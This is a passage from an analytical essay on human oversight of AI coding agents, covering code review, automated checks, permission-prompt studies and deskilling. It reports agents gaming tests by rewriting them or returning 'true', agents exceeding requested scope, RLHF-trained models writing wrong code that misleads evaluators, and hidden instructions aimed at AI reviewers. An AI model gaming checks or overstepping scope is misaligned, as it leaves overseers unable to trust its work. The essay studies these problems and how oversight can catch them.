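One objection is that nobody understands a large system anyway. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein, quoted in Tanglao (2026), points to the telephone system, which has too many layers in too many places for one person to know how all of it works. Many programmers are also wrong about how the processors beneath their software behave. If control required complete understanding, people would have lost control of their technology long before AI. Hochstein thinks this problem predates AI, but that AI will make it worse.

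Storey agrees that no one person has ever needed to understand a whole system, but holds that the team as a whole must understand enough to change it safely. Tavantzis and colleagues likewise see one person's ignorance as a problem only when nobody else can fill the gap. The shop owner doesn't know how her database stores records on a disk, but the engineers who built the database do. If an agent wrote her site's access rules and nobody has read them, no person knows how they work.

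This reply leaves open how much understanding is enough, and whether someone must already have it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is met if a person is in a position to understand the system. An engineer who could learn the access rules in an afternoon might therefore be enough, provided the shop owner can call on her. But hiring an engineer would not help in the "cognitive meltdown" that one practitioner in the review describes, in which no human could understand the system in any reasonable amount of time.

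### Relying on specialists

Managers have long trusted specialists whose work they couldn't do, and Storey lists this among the objections to her view. But when a manager delegates to an engineer, someone at the company still understands the work. A year later the manager can ask why refunds stop after 90 days, and the engineer may remember the phone call with the payment company that led to the limit.

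One practitioner in Tavantzis and colleagues' review observes that a departing engineer's understanding survives in memory, notes and chat history, whereas knowledge held only in an agent's session is lost when the session ends. Teams can reduce this loss by saving the decisions from their conversations with agents, as others in the review suggest. The next agent could then read why the 90-day rule exists. Such records considerably weaken the case against delegation, as long as someone makes sure they are accurate.

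### Explanations on request

An agent can also explain code that nobody remembers. Litt probably does this more thoroughly than most people. After a change, he has an agent write an explanation that starts with the background and goal, goes through the code in a sensible order, and ends with a five-question quiz. He doesn't send code to colleagues until he can pass the quiz.

He went further when Claude wrote a script to move his website to a framework he didn't know. When he read the script, he could say only that it looked about right. So he had Claude build a game-like control panel that let him carry out the move step by step, with the old and new sites running side by side. He felt that this gave him a similar understanding to doing the move by hand, but much faster.

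The programmer Florian Herrengt describes a less happy case in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in August. A team is trying to fix a bug for the fourth time. Someone asks the colleague who worked on the feature where its data comes from. He doesn't know, so they ask Claude. It gives a long, confident answer, and neither of them knows whether it is true.

Herrengt's scene illustrates a real difficulty but doesn't measure it. An explanation is most useful to someone who can test it. Storey warns that generated explanations can give a team the appearance of understanding and make cognitive debt harder to detect. Bainbridge similarly wondered how much operators would learn from computer displays they could take in without thinking. Litt's quiz makes him think, but if the agent has misunderstood the code, the explanation and the quiz may contain the same mistake. His control panel is better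 protection because it let him watch what the websites actually did.

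## The view that automated checks should replace human reading

A team has to read its agents' code to understand it, but agents write much faster than people read. Some engineers and researchers conclude that the team should stop trying. They argue that making people read the code protects nobody, and that people should instead exercise control through tests, AI reviewers, limits on what an agent may access or change, and specifications, which state what the software must do.

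Suppose a developer receives a 500-line change late in the afternoon. The code looks tidy, the tests pass and two more changes are waiting, so she skims it and approves. If it contains a silent defect, she will probably miss it. But the change is now recorded as reviewed by a person, so her colleagues look no further. They might have been more careful if they had known she only skimmed it.

### Monperrus's case against mandatory review

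*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) gives the fullest academic version of this argument. The first of its three claims is that agents can serve every goal of code review faster and more cheaply than people. The paper lists four goals: finding defects, enforcing style and conventions, passing on knowledge, and keeping the team aware of how the codebase is changing.

An agent looking for defects can trace how data moves through a program and consult the full files, tests and history, whereas a person usually reads only the diff. Agents can also check for known types of security flaw more systematically than a developer making an ad hoc check. Older tools already enforce formatting, and agents can enforce other conventions, such as consistent naming. They can pass on knowledge by writing explanations and updating the documentation whenever someone merges a change.

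Monperrus gives no separate argument for team awareness, the goal closest to Storey's worry about cognitive debt. A team could have excellent explanations of every change and never read them. Monperrus does accept that teams may lose the informal conversations through which they share unwritten knowledge, and suggests replacing them with pair programming and mentoring.

The second claim is that having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. Agents can produce hundreds of plausible lines containing errors that are hard to see in a diff, so reviewers approve code because it looks right and passes its tests. Agents also increase the number of changes to review, but reviewers have no more hours to review them. In Latent Space's *How to Kill the Code Review*, Ankit Jain, who runs a company that sells tools for AI-assisted development, gives data from more than 10,000 developers.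 Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose by 91%.

Thirdly, Monperrus claims that, for most routine changes, mandatory human review is no longer worth the time it takes. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and code authors often wait more than a day for useful comments. As agents catch more defects, fewer remain for people to find, but review still takes people as much time as before.

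There is some evidence that human review catches few serious bugs. Monperrus cites a Microsoft paper which concluded that reviews there "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, cites another Microsoft study, in which only 14% of 570 review comments concerned defects. However, Monperrus also mentions that reviewing more code correlates with fewer defects after release, but notes that disciplined teams might do better anyway.

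Osmani instead concludes from the 14% figure that if most review comments are about teaching, context and better approaches, a machine that catches bugs replaces only part of what reviewers do.

The evidence that agents do better than people is weaker. Monperrus lists a controlled comparison of the two as future research and admits that, without one, claims about which is better "rest on proxy evidence". The cost argument also depends on this comparison, because it matters how many defects people would find after the agents had finished. But much of the paper's evidence comes from older models, so it probably understates what agents can do now.

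Monperrus also considers how AI reviewers could fail. They might approve code when they should be unsure, so a team could require several independent agents to agree. A reviewer from the same model family as the author might share its blind spots, so a team could use a specialised model for security. An attacker could hide instructions to the reviewer in the code, and Monperrus knows of no complete defence against this.

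People would still approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible. They would also check changes that depend on requirements nobody has given the agents. This last exception may cover more changes than it seems to, since even a small change to the refund page can depend on a policy that the shop owner never mentioned.

### A team that reads no code

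*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team with two rules, that people must not write code and must not review it. McCarthy is the chief technology officer of StrongDM, which sells software that controls who can get into a company's systems.

The team soon found that tests were not enough. An agent could pass a narrow test by writing a function that always returned "true" or by rewriting the test to match the code. The team therefore wrote what it calls scenarios, stories about a user's whole path through the software, and often kept them outside the codebase. On the ordering site, a scenario might have a customer buy two mugs with a discount code, return one and get back what she paid for it.

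The team also built working copies of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs. Agents can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services. Many of the team's products contain AI and don't behave the same way each time, so the team replaced pass or fail with a measure called satisfaction, the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user. A language model helps judge the runs.

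Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that replacing human reading with automated checks is circular, since the same kind of technology writes the code and judges it. It also warns that agents told to maximise a score may do so even if the software doesn't work.

I think the measure also handles silent defects poorly. A customer whose records are exposed may be satisfied until someone reads them. To catch the fault, somebody has to write a scenario in which an intruder tries to get in. Even then, satisfaction is 99.9% if one run in a thousand leaks a customer's records and the rest go well.

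According to StrongDM, people still decide what the system should do, which situations it must handle and which constraints matter. McCarthy's account gives no figures on how many faults reached customers, so it is hard to judge how well the method works.

A team at OpenAI didn't go quite as far, making human review optional. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that the team's agents wrote about a million lines of code in five months. The agents tended to copy poor patterns already in the code, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. The engineers then wrote down their principles and had agents look for violations and propose repairs. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know whether the design of a system built this way will stay coherent over years, which is the question that Naur's compiler example raises.

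### The compiler precedent

Programmers have stopped reading code before. Until 1954, they wrote almost every program in the machine's own instructions or a close equivalent. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus recalls that they saw this as a creative art requiring human inventiveness. FORTRAN let them write something closer to ordinary mathematics, and a compiler translated it into the machine's instructions.

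*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus et al., 1957) describes a programmer who wrote 47 statements in four hours. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The first results were wrong, but he studied the output and traced the mistake to one of his own statements. He estimated that writing the instructions by hand would have taken three days, plus the time to debug them.

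If nobody was going to read the instructions, people needed other reasons to trust them. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) lists the main ones. One is a conformance suite, a standard collection of test programs that shows whether a compiler follows the rules of its language. The US National Bureau of Standards published test programs for FORTRAN in 1973. Another is a mathematical proof that a compiler preserves the meaning of what it translates. Researchers began with simple arithmetic in 1967 and had a proof for a realistic compiler by 2009. A third method, translation validation, checks each translation against its source, so nobody has to trust the compiler that made it.

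*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. A tester translates the same program with several compilers and runs the results. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know the right answer beforehand. In three years the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code from some valid program.

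Proof seems to have helped a great deal. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, was the only compiler tested that Csmith could not get to produce wrong code, despite about six years of processor time. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes this result. But ordinary compilers improved too. Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later ran a million random programs through CompCert and GCC, a widely used compiler without such a proof. He found no errors from CompCert and one from GCC. In another million, he found none from either.

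So programmers stopped reading machine instructions long before compilers were free of silent defects. This helps the case for automated checks, because it suggests they don't have to be perfect before people can sensibly rely on them. It is also a warning, because compilers still had silent defects when the Csmith paper appeared, 54 years after the FORTRAN paper.

### Why agents are not compilers

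Ferris and Bonilla call the analogy useful but limited. An agent has to guess what an incomplete request means, acts in environments that change as it works, and may edit its own tests.

The rules of C fix what a program means, so if two compilers turn the same source code into programs that behave differently, at least one compiler has a bug. The instruction "let customers return part of an order" doesn't say whether to refund the postage, so two agents could handle it differently without either being wrong. Comparing their versions might still be worthwhile, because the shop owner would learn that she needs to decide whether to refund it.

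When a compiler mistranslates a program, the source code is still intact, so the programmer can fix the compiler and try again. But an agent that runs the wrong command on a live database could delete the only record of last month's orders. An agent told to make the tests pass might also change the tests, whereas a compiler can't rewrite its conformance suite.

Osmani adds that nobody can certify an agent the way people certified older code generators, because agents don't reliably give the same answer twice. Translation validation therefore looks like the closest precedent, since it checks each result separately. But it compares the result with a precise source, and an agent's supervisor may have only a few sentences to check against.

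Defenders of automated checks have practical answers. Jain wants people to define success in acceptance criteria before an agent starts work, with the checks based on those criteria. This avoids the problem Wang and colleagues raised about agents writing their own tests. Jain would also limit what an agent can change, so that one sent to fix a date bug could touch only the relevant file and its tests. Changes to logins or database structure would go to a person, however confident the agent is, and a separate agent would try to break the result. StrongDM's copied services and outside scenarios serve similar purposes.

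Jain describes a trial of this approach in Aviator's *I said code review was dead*. His team spent two days writing and reviewing a specification with 65 acceptance criteria, and an agent then produced about 6,000 lines of code. A second agent checked the code in six minutes and reported that it met 60 criteria, failed four and partly met one. This check found faults without anyone reading the code, but it can't reveal faults outside the 65 criteria.

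One reader of Jain's first article replied that people underestimate how hard it is to write a full specification compared with just writing the code. Jain answers that the specification doesn't have to be longer than an ordinary product brief, and that AI can help write it. But a shorter specification leaves the agent more to guess and gives the checks less to test.

### Cognitive debt as leverage

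In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, Haldar questions whether losing some understanding is bad. People take on debt deliberately. A mortgage lets a family buy a house decades before it could pay cash, and a young company may accept messy code to find out quickly what customers want. Borrowing this way, which financiers call leverage, increases both gains and losses. A team might likewise accept cognitive debt to work faster.

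Haldar accepts, as Hochstein does, that nobody understands every layer of a system, and thinks this can be useful. A good abstraction lets an app developer ignore the layers beneath the app and think about the app. The developer needs to understand the layer that matters for a decision well enough to make it.

Haldar thinks that most agents' code is not yet safe to treat this way, but that code for some kinds of application already is. In the meantime, people have to supervise automation that is almost good enough. Haldar cites Bainbridge, as the defenders of understanding do, but concludes that people are terrible monitors.

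The comparison with borrowing is fair, but a borrower usually knows how much she owes. A team may discover its cognitive debt only when it tries to change something, as in many of the accounts Tavantzis and colleagues collected. The shop owner would also be risking her customers' privacy without their consent. Haldar's argument is much more convincing for a prototype that holds nobody's data.

### What the supervisor would control

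Ferris and Bonilla studied the operator of a healthcare platform, who was in roughly the shop owner's position. She had no formal training in software engineering, and agents wrote and reviewed her code. She approved the plan for each feature, tried the result in a private copy of the system and decided what went live. The system prevented the agents from accessing real patient data. She exercised control mainly at the points where an agent's work would become permanent or affect the practice.

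By Sterz and colleagues' conditions, this gave her considerable causal power, because she could refuse any release and the limits on access applied even when she wasn't watching. Self-control is also easier when a person makes a few important decisions instead of reading hundreds of diffs. Fitting intentions remain a concern, because someone with a Friday deadline can loosen the acceptance criteria as easily as skim a diff.

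The hard part for the operator was finding out what was true, because she depended on other software's reports for anything she couldn't try herself. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. Another report left out checks that had returned no result, so if ten out of a hundred checks had never run and the other ninety had passed, it would have shown a perfect score.

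She learned not to trust a test just because it passed. To find out whether a test worked, she had the fault it was meant to catch recreated. This is an excellent habit, and people can follow it without reading code, but they need to know which faults to try.

The shop owner's skill gap would cause the same difficulty with a specification as with code. She can write the criteria for refunds, but she won't mention security risks she has never heard of. If an agent drafts the specification for her, she has to approve it without being able to tell what is missing.

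A public body could write one conformance suite for everyone who used FORTRAN compilers, so users didn't each have to write their own. Security specialists could similarly write checks for the dangers common to shopping sites, and the shop owner would add the rules of her own business. They could start from published standards. Ferris and Bonilla compared the operator's checks with four such standards and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 relevant items, which left 15 gaps for her to look into. But the specialists couldn't determine from a standard whether a courier should see a customer's phone number, so they would still need to ask the shop owner.

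## Whether people notice faults in an agent's work

The three views differ partly over whether supervisors notice bad work. Approving work gives a supervisor control only if she refuses bad work, which requires noticing that it is bad. People who want humans to stop reading code expect that she usually won't notice. Two experiments from 2026 counted how many planted faults people caught. One planted defects in code, and the other planted dangerous commands among routine permission prompts.

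### Silent defects in small programs

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote software with a coding agent. All knew some Python, and six rated themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and seven advanced. Each person had six tasks, and each task called for one function that a gym might need, such as calculating what every member owes.

The researchers chose whether the agent's first version of the code for each task would be correct or faulty. It was correct in two of the six tasks. In two it had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the checks participants had to run before handing the work over. In the other two it failed those checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants did one task of each kind, saw their results, and then did three more. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the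 agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

One silent defect was in the billing task, where the function had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The faulty version ignored refunds, so a member who had paid $40 and got it all back would still have a total of $40. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would not, because the code handled cancellations correctly. The shop owner could try the refund test on her own site without reading any code, if she thought of it.

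Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The rate varied widely by task. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing defect, but only one fixed the defect in a function meant to merge overlapping classes. The function also merged classes that ran back to back, because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than".

More skilled programmers resolved a larger share of their silent defects. The share was 16.7% for beginners, 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced programmers. The groups were small, and the beginners resolved only two defects. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect.

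Participants rarely knew when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager would therefore learn very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure. Asking how carefully they checked might work slightly better, because the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other said, on average, that they had been more thorough on the one they caught.

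People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect after they found it, so slowing everyone down wouldn't necessarily double the number of defects they catch. On the tasks where they resolved the defect, people also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

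A visible failure seems to have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when the agent had done a task correctly in between. One good result may have been enough to restore their trust, but the second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

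### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced what each person did before handing over the code. In six of the 43 misses, the participant relied only on the required checks. In 23, the participant added only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five, the participant tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there. In another five, the participant produced output that exposed the defect but didn't recognise it. In the last four, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

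These misses have different causes. A miss is a failure of attention if the person could recognise the fault but doesn't look properly, and a failure of skill if she looks and still can't tell, or doesn't know where to look. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, attention is part of self-control, while skill affects epistemic access. The six people who stopped at the required checks probably failed in attention, and most of the last 14 misses look like failures of skill. The 23 in the middle could be either, because someone who only reruns the example may not be trying hard or may not know what else to try.

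The second round suggests that inattention explains some of these failures. Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects before seeing their first results and 18 of 35 afterward. They made extra checks no more often than before, but more of those checks addressed the actual requirements. One participant said that failing a task they had felt good about made them suspect a trap. Three short tasks would not have made participants much better programmers, although practice with this kind of task may have helped.

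Another experiment casts some doubt on how much skill helps people notice faults. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result, so it works as a small specification. Participants recognised 74% of correct AI-written assertions as correct, but only 49% of incorrect ones as incorrect, about the same as guessing. They were equally confident in both cases. The study found no evidence that more experienced programmers did better.

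This is a problem for anyone who hopes to approve an agent's specification instead of its code. Explanations in plain English didn't help either. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, people judged less accurately than with an exact explanation and felt more confident than with no explanation. This gives some experimental support to Storey's worry that explanations can create an appearance of understanding.

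Both experiments used short exercises in code that the participants had no stake in. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants described the tasks as low-stakes and said they would check more if the work were serious. People may catch more faults in code they know and care about, but a real change is also much longer than one function, and nobody tells the reviewer that a researcher may have planted a fault, which could make faults easier to miss.

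### One dangerous command among many

The second large experiment concerned permission prompts. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers. They knew only that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

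The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, the model that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
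|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, or about 5%. Using both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

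Testers also did worse later in a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. People don't forget which commands are dangerous during a session, so this looks like a failure of attention. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared, and the testers who clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with.

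Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If one in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

When Claude presents a plan, by contrast, users reject it 39% of the time. Plans come up less often than commands, and users are likely to have opinions about what they cover. Users may reject a plan simply because they want something different, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch faults. But it does suggest that people push back when a decision seems worth making, which supports the emphasis that defenders of delegation place on plan approval.

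How often bad actions occur may also matter. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks, such as handling email and payments. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action individually let through 96 of 238 such actions (40%). They did far better than Anthropic's testers, despite knowing less about software. Bad actions were much more frequent in Yan's study, but the prompts also described everyday matters such as spending money, so the better result can't be attributed to frequency alone.

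### How much the comparison proves

Anthropic was evaluating its own product and used the result to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also had little reason to care, because they worked in an environment built for the study, where a deleted database would not have harmed them. Developers working with their own company's data might be more alert.

The 89% figure counts only catches, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In an earlier test, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, which gives some reassurance that it doesn't block too much. But it also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, independently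 found that Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions when the user's request hadn't stated the limits.

The classifier's true catch rate depends on the kind of action, and it may be much lower than 89% for actions whose danger depends on what the user meant. The finding about people is better supported, since it agrees with what Bainbridge wrote about monotonous monitoring. Willison, who often criticises the security of coding agents, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that the classifier still missed 11%.

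The study also did not examine code quality. A command that wipes a database looks dangerous to anyone who reads it and knows the language, but a faulty access rule may look ordinary. A classifier that stops the command might not stop the faulty rule, and whether an AI reviewer can help a person find that rule is a separate question.

### Programs that learned to pass inspection

In these experiments, the researchers chose the faults. An older paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether training could make a model's faults harder for people to spot. It examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers people approve of.

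Wen and colleagues rewarded a small model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward stood in for a human verdict on every program, which would have cost too much to collect. They chose it because their evaluators, students with Python experience, usually checked a program by writing two or three simple tests.

Ten evaluators then had up to ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests. They accepted 29.6% of wrong programs from the original model and 47.9% from the trained one, although the trained model was hardly any better at writing correct programs. Its wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, and were more tangled and harder to read. The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests.

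Later work has weakened the study, mostly in its other half, on questions about stories. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the stories so short that over 85% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. When they restored the full stories, used a newer model and made some smaller fixes, training made the answers much more accurate, and the misleading pattern disappeared from their simulated results.

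The programming half had a milder version of the problem. The study's code cut off about a third of the task descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming effect, though they didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. Wen and colleagues reply there that cutting inputs short is common in practice, and stand by their claim.

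The exact size of the effect is therefore doubtful, and a small model from 2024 is a poor guide to how often today's agents mislead people. But it is still plausible that if training rewards a model for passing the checks people tend to make, the faults that survive will be the ones those checks miss. When Wen and colleagues rewarded full correctness instead, the model's wrong programs misled people far less often. So a supervisor can become worse at catching faults because the agent has changed, even if the supervisor is as skilled and attentive as before.

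### Matching the remedy to the cause

A third reason supervisors miss some faults is that they never see the relevant facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The request looks harmless because it doesn't show that the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

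Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge an agent's requests for approval, half of which broke the user's instructions. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55.0% of the bad requests. This fell to 43.3% when the prompt showed the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it showed the original instructions and a log of earlier steps. It was 24.2% when the prompt arranged the same facts to show what the action would lead to, although that last improvement could be due to chance. The volunteers took about twice as long with the fuller prompts and also approved slightly fewer harmless requests.

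Coding agents raise the same difficulty. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking the user to approve running a setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains, which even an alert expert can't judge from the prompt.

The remedy depends on why people miss faults. A developer who already recognizes dangerous commands needs fewer prompts rather than more training, so that she can examine each one properly, and she can leave the routine ones to a classifier. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, by contrast, needed better prompts.

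The shop owner's trouble with her access rules is mainly a lack of skill. She can't read the rules, so fewer interruptions would do little to help her check them. She needs to learn what to test, or to have someone who knows the subject examine the rules or write the tests for her. Developers who already have the skill also need to keep it, and delegating work to agents may make that harder.

A team can test whether a reviewer missed a fault through inattention, missing background or lack of skill. Suppose she approves a change with a faulty refund calculation. A colleague could show her the change again, tell her that it contains a fault and give her half an hour to find it. If she finds it, she probably wasn't paying enough attention the first time. If she doesn't, the colleague could add the missing background, such as the shop's refund policy. If she still can't find it, she lacks the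 skill. A company that skips this test and tells everyone to review more carefully assumes that every miss is a failure of attention.

### Measuring the skill gap itself

None of these experiments measures how the skill gap between agent and supervisor affects oversight. Dissanayake and colleagues compared people of different skill, but their tasks were single functions that the better programmers could presumably have written themselves, and the agent was wrong by design. They didn't test oversight of an agent that is generally better than its supervisor and occasionally makes a mistake. Wen and colleagues note that they did not vary their evaluators' ability.

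A better experiment would have professional developers supervise a current agent in their own codebases. Each developer would review some changes in her specialty and some outside it. For example, a web developer might review changes to her site's pages and to its payment database. Comparing each developer's two sets of reviews would keep differences in diligence between people from being mistaken for differences in skill. Each developer would also write a few comparable changes by hand, and independent experts would grade these alongside the agent's without knowing who wrote which. The grades would directly measure the gap between the developer's skill and the agent's, so the researchers wouldn't have to rely on job titles or self-ratings.

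The agent's own mistakes would make the most realistic test, but they may be rare, and researchers might miss some too. The researchers could add silent defects based on mistakes that agents have made, with the company's consent and a safeguard against merging them. The planted defects would have to be about equally hard for a specialist to find in both areas. Otherwise, the experiment might only show that database defects are harder to find than web defects. Recruiting database engineers to review the same two sets of changes would help to check this, because they should find more of the database defects than the web defects.

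To separate attention from skill, the researchers could also plant a few faults that any programmer would recognise if they looked carefully. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) similarly gave students code suggestions that didn't fit what they were trying to do. A developer who misses the obvious faults isn't paying attention, but one who misses only the database faults probably lacks the skill to find them. The researchers would then show each reviewer the code she had missed faults in and warn her that something was wrong with it.

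The researchers would have to count good changes that developers wrongly reject as well as bad ones they accept, since a reviewer could catch every defect by rejecting everything. They would also need many more defects than Dissanayake and colleagues had. Suppose developers catch 55% of silent defects in their specialty and 40% outside it. A simple comparison would need about 170 defects on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, even if every decision were independent of the others. Comparing each developer's reviews inside and outside her specialty could reduce that number, but the study would still need a sizeable company that is willing to cooperate and to learn how many faults its reviewers miss.

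## Whether people who delegate coding keep the skill to supervise it

A developer who can find a faulty access rule today may have lost that skill in three years if she leaves the work to an agent, as Bainbridge's operators lost theirs by leaving work to machines. She might also never learn a skill she would have picked up by writing the code herself, or she might have the skill but not understand the program she is responsible for. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses "deskilling" for experts who get worse because they stop practising and "never-skilling" for novices who never become good.

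Some of these problems are easier to fix than others. A database engineer with twenty years' experience who hasn't followed how an agent built the payment database can probably work it out in an afternoon, but a graduate who has only ever delegated may not be able to work it out at all. Experiments have tested learning and understanding, mostly in sessions of an hour or two, but hardly anyone has measured whether working programmers lose their skills.

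### Understanding a program the agent wrote

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a web game, a version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited their files and showed them each edit to accept or reject. The other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general help with syntax, in snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write the game themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

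Afterwards, the students answered questions they had not been expecting about their own code. Since every program was different, a language model wrote up to 12 questions for each student. Some questions were about which functions the code contained, or which of two equivalent snippets came from it. Others were about what a snippet was for, or what would happen to the game if part of the code changed. The students could see only the snippets in the questions.

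The agent users had built more accurate games in less time, but they averaged about 67% on the questions, compared with 84% for the chatbot users. The gap was widest in recognising their own code, where chatbot users picked the right snippet 96% of the time and agent users 59%. Guessing would give 50%. People naturally remember lines they have typed, and a supervisor can manage without that kind of memory. The more worrying result is that agent users identified a snippet's purpose only 63% of the time, compared with 86% for chatbot users.

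The groups scored almost the same, 74% and 75%, on questions about what a change would do, which is the knowledge Naur thought a programmer needs most. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the game behaved but not its code. Each student answered at most three of these questions, so the study could easily have missed a gap of ten points.

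The students then had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well. According to the researchers' statistical model, the agent users' better starting code raised their scores by about 18 percentage points, while their weaker comprehension lowered them by about 20. The estimate for comprehension is less certain than it looks, because students who understood their code better may also have differed in other ways that affected their scores. Good code may partly make up for poor understanding, at least in programs as small as these, where the agent users' game logic averaged only 125 lines.

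When they had the agent, students who had done badly on an earlier web programming quiz built games as accurate as everyone else's, but they understood their code less well than stronger students did. With the chatbot, the stronger students also built better games. An employer who looks only at finished work may therefore find it harder to tell which developers could supervise an agent.

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, questioned 55 students about programming tasks immediately afterwards and again 48 hours later. Students who had used ChatGPT remembered 41% at first and 39% later, while those who had used web search remembered 53% and then 52%. The ChatGPT users seem to have taken in less to begin with, rather than forgotten it faster.

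The students in Balepur and colleagues' study had a fair idea of how well they understood their code, unlike the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, who were confident about defects they had missed. A team might therefore find it useful to ask people which parts of a program they don't understand. But being aware of gaps in their understanding didn't stop the students from preferring the agent.

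### Whether a stronger agent would help

Much better models have replaced GPT-4.1. Using one would mainly affect the agent users, since the chatbot users would still have to write the game themselves.

A current agent would probably widen the gap in comprehension. Agent users sent about six prompts each, and in 79% of those prompts they simply copied requirements from the task. A current agent could probably build the whole game from one prompt, which would give users even fewer reasons to look at the code.

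A stronger agent could also make the code easier to understand. Some students complained that their agents made unexpected changes, and one student's agent added features nobody had asked for. Students whose game logic took fewer lines tended to understand it better, so an agent that wrote concise code and did only what was asked might help. Better explanations would help only people who asked for them, and students asked for explanations in fewer than 5% of their prompts.

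Much therefore depends on what people do with the agent's work. Seven students who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for six who accepted them by sending the next prompt. But the file-by-file group knew more about web programming to start with, and still scored lower on average than the chatbot users.

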